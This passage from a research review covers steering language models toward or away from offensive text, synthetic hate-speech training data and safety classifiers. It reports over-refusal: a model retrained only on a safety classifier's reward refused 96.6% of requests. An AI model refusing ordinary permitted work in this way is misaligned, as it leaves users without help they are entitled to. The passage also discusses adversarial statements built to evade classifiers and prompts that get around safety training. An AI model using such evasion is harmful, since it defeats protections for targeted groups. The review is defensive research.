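| GeDi | 86.0% | 91.3% | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 62.4% | 43.8 | 35.9 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 61.0% | 142.1 | 181.8 |

DExperts steers equally well toward positive and negative text, with a perplexity of about 46 in both directions. GeDi and PPLM are better at steering toward negative text, but their perplexity is higher when they do.

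The balance disappears when the prompt's sentiment is the opposite of the target. DExperts made 64% of continuations negative after very positive prompts, but only 36% positive after very negative ones. Human raters saw the same asymmetry. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse, though readers may find the sudden change odd.

Dathathri and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of PPLM's text, but their main results combine positive and negative steering. Raters found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of GPT-2's texts and 39.6% of PPLM's. The figure rose to 73.7% when the program also picked the best of several PPLM drafts.

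Steering toward offense probably requires a larger change in the model's output than steering away from it. The minimum KL divergence is again −ln A nats, where A is now the share of texts that already have the desired quality. For sentiment on neutral prompts, A is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.69 nats in either direction. But if 3% of texts are offensive, removing them all requires at least 0.03 nats, while making every text offensive requires at least 3.5, more than a hundred times as much. Provocative prompts or hateful examples shrink the difference by making offensive text more likely before steering.

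### Does synthetic offense train good classifiers?

Training on ToxiGen made classifiers better at judging human-written text, but the gain on machine-written text was much larger. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT, a model already trained on abusive posts, on ToxiGen. Its AUC rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71 on three collections of human-written text, and from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own machine-written test statements.

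*ToxiCraft* (2024) and *ToxiLab* (2024) describe the earlier evidence on synthetic training data as mixed. *ToxiLab* compares six open models and finds that further training makes their toxic text more reliable and more varied.

For greater variety, Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 speakers, which produced 791,283 texts. Half of the requests were for negative views, but only 13.9% of the texts counted as hate speech in a vote among six classifiers and language models. The vote matched the majority of human raters on 87% of a sample of 400. The researchers selected 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, as training data.

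They report that further training on this data raised the average F1 score of every classifier they tried. However, one of their four tests uses machine-written text, and the table separates it from the other three, which use posts written by people. The first three classifiers had already trained on human-labeled toxic or hateful text, while Llama is a general language model.

| Classifier | F1 on machine-written text, before and after | Average F1 on human-written text, before and after |
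|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT version) | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

Training on synthetic text does little or nothing to improve a classifier's performance on human posts if it has already been trained on plenty of real hate speech. Synthetic text is more valuable as a substitute for real data. DeBERTa-v3, a small model with no earlier training on hate speech, averaged 73.7 on the human-written tests after training on the synthetic data alone, about the same as LFTW-RoBERTa.

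Having more models write the examples improved the classifier more than adding examples did. With 10,000 examples about five groups, a classifier averaged 72.4 when one model wrote them all and 76.4 when eight models did. The full set, nearly seven times as large and covering all 34 groups, reached only 77.6. The effect of covering more groups is less clear, since 20,000 examples about ten groups gave 74.3, lower than the 76.4 from 10,000 examples about five.

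Synthetic text may be most useful for detecting new kinds of hate, which have few human-written examples so far. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 examples on topics such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training Llama on them raised its F1 on a benchmark of such posts from 61.0 to 76.7.

### Does it train good rewriting systems?

Systems that turn offensive sentences into polite ones learn from pairs of offensive and polite versions of the same sentence. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used language models to write the offensive versions. They trained a system on each resulting dataset and tested it on offensive sentences written by people.

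The rewriter trained on human pairs scored 0.481 on a measure that combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Rewriters trained on synthetic offensive versions of the same polite sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459, or 5 to 11% lower, and those trained on offensive versions of negative movie reviews scored 0.322 to 0.362. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, also chose the output of the rewriter trained on human pairs more often, though sometimes by only 51% to 49%, excluding ties.

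Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the models' insults. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The human data also contained the most distinct insults, 390, and the rewriter trained on it left the fewest insults in place.

There is little support for this explanation. Across the ten synthetic sets, the number of different insults has almost no correlation with the number that the rewriter failed to remove (about 0.1, in the opposite direction to the one the explanation predicts). The sets based on movie reviews had more different insults on average than the others but gave the worst scores, mainly because their rewriters changed the meaning of the text more. Repetition may still do harm, since a count of different insults ignores how often each one appears.

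The offensive half of the pair seems to be the hard part for language models to write. In an earlier study that Pletenev and colleagues cite, models wrote polite versions of offensive sentences written by people. Rewriters trained on these pairs did about as well as those trained entirely on human text.

### Should researchers publish it?

Hartvigsen and colleagues released the ToxiGen statements, the examples used to generate them and the code. They concede that others could use the method to spread machine-written hate speech, but argue that ignoring this possibility won't make it go away and that better classifiers protect the people targeted by such speech. Zhang and colleagues argue that their work doesn't create the ability to generate hate speech, because the language models they used are already open to anyone.

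Zhang and colleagues admit that combining the steps into one system that works at scale may add to the risk. They released their code and speaker descriptions but only a sample of the training texts. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use controlled generation to write extremist material. Pletenev and colleagues, who switched off a model's safety training for their experiments, give a similar warning about doing so. Saglam and Kalogerias expect little harm from a reversed TIDE because it applies to base models, which only continue a text. That is plausible because such models already write offensive text readily when prompted toward it.

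A fixed collection of offensive sentences probably helps a harasser very little, because the internet is full of them. ALICE's statements are more worrying because Hartvigsen and colleagues designed them to get past classifiers. Among statements that people judged toxic, HateBERT missed 59% of ALICE's and 27% of the others. But publishing ALICE's statements also lets developers train classifiers to catch them. Training HateBERT on these statements raised its AUC on new ones from 0.44 to 1.00.

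The code is riskier to publish than the statements. Anyone who has it can run the attack again on the improved classifier, or aim it at a group that the published data doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues released the code and held back most of the statements. By that reasoning, releasing the statements and holding back the code would have limited misuse more.

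## Do models that follow instructions still need a separate classifier?

Models that follow instructions probably don't need a separate classifier to keep ordinary replies polite. Asking a chat model for a milder tone works at least as well as steering its choice of words. Developers still use separate classifiers, mostly to check what a model has written, because models don't always follow instructions, users try to get around safety training, and many people run models they didn't train.

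### Asking instead of steering

Most steering methods were designed for base models, which only continue a text. Chat models also go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies, so a developer can tell them what tone to use. Some developers already rely on this training. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the extra filters for Gemini 2.5 and later models are off by default "due to the model's inherent safety". Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, used base models to generate unsafe replies for training its Qwen3Guard classifiers, because instruction-tuned models rarely produced any.

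Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared instructing a model with steering its output. For each of 50 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, they generated one continuation per method and had three crowd workers rate it from 1 to 10. The instruction was a plain one that nobody had tried to optimize. NeuroLogic, one of the steering methods, generates the most likely continuation of each candidate token and uses the classifier to score it.

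| Version of Mistral 7B | Method | Non-toxicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 6.48 | 7.49 |
| Base | Best of several drafts | 6.84 | 7.42 |
| Base | DExperts | 7.22 | 7.15 |
| Base | FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.68 |
| Instruction-tuned | Best of several drafts | 6.56 | 7.52 |
| Instruction-tuned | FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.61 |
| Instruction-tuned | NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.48 |
| Instruction-tuned | Request with two examples | 7.72 | 7.59 |
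| Instruction-tuned | Request only | 7.86 | 7.66 |
| – | Written by one of the researchers | 7.92 | 7.54 |

The request gave the least toxic text of any automatic method, with no loss of fluency. Instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to have helped, since choosing among drafts worked no better on the tuned model than on the base one. Requests also worked best on two other models, Falcon and MPT, although Ashok and Póczos steered only the base versions of those models.

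The lead over NeuroLogic is 0.38 points, and the paper reports a typical standard deviation of 0.43. A lead of this size over 50 texts is probably real if that figure describes single texts, but it could be chance if the figure describes the averages. The comparison also does not include a request and a classifier used together, the combination a cautious developer would probably want.

Raters judged fluency but not coherence, and instructing a model can damage coherence too. In a parallel test, a model instructed to write positive text continued the prompt "And ignorance of them contributes" with "to the overall quality of life". This is fluent and cheerful but implies that ignorance is beneficial.

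### Seven ways to suit one user

People differ in how much offensive language they tolerate, and a general request for politeness ignores this. Diaconescu and colleagues tested seven ways of fitting Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to individual users without retraining it. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and estimated each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity:

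sensitivity = sum over replies of [(1 − rating/100) × toxicity score] / sum over replies of (1 − rating/100)

The toxicity scores come from Perspective. Suppose a user gave 90 points to a reply with an insult score of 0.05 and 20 points to a reply with a score of 0.40. The disliked reply gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.1, so the user's sensitivity to insults is (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40) / 0.9, or 0.36. A plain average would be 0.23.

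Each method used this profile to produce new replies to 200 prompts. The researchers compared each reply's Perspective scores with those of the user's favorite reply to the same prompt and averaged the differences over the six categories. The table shows how much of the original gap each method closed, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | What it does | Gap closed | Fit to the individual |
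|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | Puts a safety instruction and three examples before the prompt | 47.4% ± 7.0 | Near chance |
| Activation steering | Shifts hidden states along a general direction plus a personal one | 34.6% ± 0.9 | More targeted |
| Classifier-guided decoding | Lowers the logits of tokens that Detoxify scores as toxic | 33.6% ± 8.5 | More targeted |
| Choosing among eight drafts | Picks the draft nearest the user's target | 31.2% ± 3.9 | More targeted |
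| Expert and anti-expert | Contrasts the model's predictions under two different prompts | 28.9% ± 5.2 | Near chance |
| Choosing among eight drafts, second version | Also allows for correlations between categories | 28.5% ± 3.9 | More targeted |
| Prompt rewriting | Has Mistral 7B reword the request first | 28.4% ± 8.6 | Near chance |

Prompting with examples leads the other methods by at least two to three standard errors, so its lead is probably real. The order of the other six means little. Expert and anti-expert steering closed only 2% of the gap in a preliminary run, but later closed 29% at the same strength.

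However, prompting produced the lowest score of the seven methods on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and prompt rewriting also did badly. Perhaps examples about offensive language make it harder for a model to answer exam questions. Surprisingly, choosing among drafts preserved less knowledge than the three methods that act during generation, even though it does not interfere with the model. This is probably because the drafts were sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.8, and the program chose among them by toxicity, not correctness.

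The methods ranked differently again on fluency. Expert and anti-expert steering had the lowest perplexity, and both prompting methods also did well. Classifier-guided decoding and activation steering had moderate perplexity.

### Did the replies fit the user?

A method can close much of the gap by making everyone's replies milder, without fitting them to any particular user. To test for this, Diaconescu and colleagues listed each user's improvement in each of the six categories and subtracted the average over all users. They did the same with the user's sensitivity profile, then computed the cosine between the two lists, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

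With only two categories, insults and threats, a user might be 0.10 more sensitive to insults than average and 0.05 less sensitive to threats. If the method improves this user's insult score by 0.04 more than average and the threat score by 0.02 less, the cosine is 1. If the two improvements are swapped, it is −0.8. The researchers took the median cosine over users and compared it with the result after randomly reassigning the profiles.

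Although prompting with examples had closed the most distance, it scored near chance on this test, probably because the examples depend only on the category to which the user is most sensitive. Two people with the same top category get the same kind of guidance, even if the rest of their profiles are very different. Expert and anti-expert steering has the same limitation. By contrast, classifier-guided decoding weights all six categories by the user's sensitivity at every token.

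The test may be flawed because people who discuss heated subjects see more insulting replies, which raises their estimated sensitivity to insults. Their prompts also leave more room for improvement, so any method that reduces insults would seem to suit them. But this bias should also have helped the prompting methods, which stayed near chance, so it probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

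A personal target can also lead the program to choose offensive text that a user tolerates but may not want. When the program chooses among drafts, a user more sensitive than 80% of the others gets a target at the 20th percentile of toxicity. A user more sensitive than only 10% gets a target at the 90th percentile, so the program looks for a fairly toxic draft.

In the study's examples, steering changed the content of replies as well as their tone. When asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model wrote about conquests and wars. Classifier-guided decoding turned the answer toward compassion and tolerance, which brought its toxicity scores 94.5% closer to the target. The scores don't measure which answer is more accurate or balanced. In another case, a user asked the chatbot how many people it would kill. The unsteered reply, which began "Killing even one human being is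 always wrong", scored much further from the target than the draft the program chose, "I love everything about humanity". The user preferred a calm statement that the chatbot has no wish to harm anyone.

Prompting with examples did well for white and mixed-race users, while classifier-guided decoding did well for Asian and Hispanic users. For mixed-race users, prompt rewriting left replies further from the target than no steering did. The groups differ in size, so the differences between them may not hold in a larger sample.

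The main weakness is that no user read the steered replies. Perspective's scores supplied both the profiles and the measure of success, so its known bias against identity terms and dialect could affect both. The researchers steered with Detoxify instead of Perspective, but Detoxify was trained on similar data. The profiles also depend on which replies people had seen. Since sensitivity is a weighted average of toxicity scores, someone who has only seen replies scoring up to 0.1 for insults can't get a sensitivity above 0.1, however much they hate insults. The study shows that the methods can move scores toward an inferred target, but not that users would prefer the results.

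### What a separate classifier adds

The case for a separate classifier is clearest for base models, because they have no safety training. Singh and colleagues point out that screening prompts isn't enough, since Mistral-7B sometimes continues a harmless-looking prompt with abuse.

Instruction-tuned models can also fail when users try to make them. Qwen tested its small chat model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. Many of the harmful prompts were written to get around safety training. One judge rated only 47.5% of the replies safe, and another rated 64.7% safe. These figures cover harms ranging from hate speech to weapons, so the rate for offensive language alone could be quite different.

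A classifier can reduce such failures without retraining the chat model. Qwen combined its word-by-word classifier with an existing system, CARE, which holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the classifier flags something, CARE rolls the text back and has the model try again, up to five times. The share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users would have waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. A language model judge also rated the replies higher, at 66.4 compared with 50.0, though it may have counted safety as part of quality.

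Using a classifier to retrain the chat model is riskier. When Qwen rewarded Qwen3-4B only for replies that its classifier labeled safe, 99.7% of the model's replies were safe, but it refused 96.6% of requests, up from 12.9%. If that figure covers the whole test set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests. Its refusals were presumably fluent, so measuring perplexity would not have revealed the problem. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing to the reward reduced refusals to 5.3%, with 86.5% of replies safe.

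A separate classifier also gives a developer scores to inspect. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that return separate scores for the probability and severity of each category of harm. A developer can see which category caused a block and change only that category's threshold, whereas an instruction such as "be polite" produces no score. Google also leaves the filter unchanged for model versions it has already released, which avoids the problem researchers had with Perspective.

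### Screening text as it appears

Chatbots usually show a reply while they are still writing it, so a classifier that waits for the end is too late. One that starts earlier has trouble classifying unfinished sentences. Guided decoding should make a word less likely if an insult will probably follow it, but a screener should interrupt only after an insult has appeared.

To train its streaming classifier, Qwen looked for the token at which a reply becomes unsafe. It cut the reply after each token and had several models continue it. A token counted as the turning point only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and another model, told to judge only the text up to that token, also found that text unsafe. During use, the classifier must flag two tokens in a row before it raises an alarm. On 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the first alarm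 fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter version's F1 was about two points lower when reading token by token than when reading the whole reply.

Checking a reply many times also gives a classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-sentence replies. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that checks on single tokens often cause false alarms, and it checks whole sentences instead. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) used a threshold meant to stop harmful answers early. Its classifier interrupted 95.0% of them, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which is far too many for an ordinary chatbot.

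Passing doubtful cases to a better classifier helps. In the same study, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the classifier judged only the half of cases it was most confident about. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a deployed system in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and a stronger classifier checks only what looks suspicious. The first version, which lacked this arrangement, increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, though Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The new version refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use and adds about 1% to computation.

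Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to detect help with weapons, not offensive language. People disagree much more about what is offensive than about what counts as help with weapons, so an offensiveness classifier would probably have more false positives at the same detection rate.

### When offensive wording is wanted

A crime novelist may need a character who insults people, a journalist may have to quote a slur, and a moderator may want a summary of an abusive thread. A fixed threshold treats all three like ordinary abuse if they get the same score. Google suggests that developers of video game dialogue allow more content in its "Dangerous" category. This helps when one setting suits the whole application, but it is crude for a game that also has a customer service chatbot.

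Google Cloud's documentation contains a good example of an unnecessary block, in which the reply harasses nobody. The developer tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With every category at its strictest setting, the filter classifies the reply as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, and returns nothing. Both scores count as "medium", so the reply would get through only if the developer set the filter to block only high scores.

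Filters based only on the probability that text is unsafe ignore how severe it is, as do Perspective's scores. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, although the second describes something worse. Such a filter could therefore block the milder sentence in a novelist's draft but allow the more violent one.

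Default settings differ between companies. Microsoft sorts text into four severity levels in each of four categories, including hate. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that the default medium threshold sometimes blocks legitimate text, and recommended a custom filter. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default.

Qwen instead added a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context. It trained one strict classifier and one lenient one, and gave the label to cases on which they disagreed. A developer can then decide whether to treat these cases as safe or unsafe. With the 4-billion-parameter classifier, the better choice depended on the dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to chatbots, treating them as safe gave an F1 of 82.8 and treating them as unsafe gave 69.5. On Aegis, which was labeled under a stricter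 policy, treating them as safe gave 76.3 and treating them as unsafe gave 90.8.

A classifier that reads written rules can make finer distinctions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A publisher could write a policy that allows insults between fictional characters but not insults aimed at the reader. OpenAI recommends the model for subtle or fast-changing rules where speed matters less. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives its F1 on ToxicChat as about 80%. The report also warns that the model can be slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still do better.

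Fiction can also be a pretext for a harmful request. In one of Qwen's test prompts, a user asks, supposedly for a thriller, how somebody could make a grandmother's fall look accidental. The original Qwen3-4B gave a detailed scheme. The version trained for both safety and helpfulness helped with the novel by writing about motive, suspense and false clues instead.

A looser filter won't help a novelist whose chat model softens every villain, because the filter only blocks what the model has already written. In the test mentioned earlier, a request alone almost never produced toxic text, and adjusting the logits worked more often. Steering may therefore remain useful for writers who want convincing insults, even if a request is enough to keep insults out.
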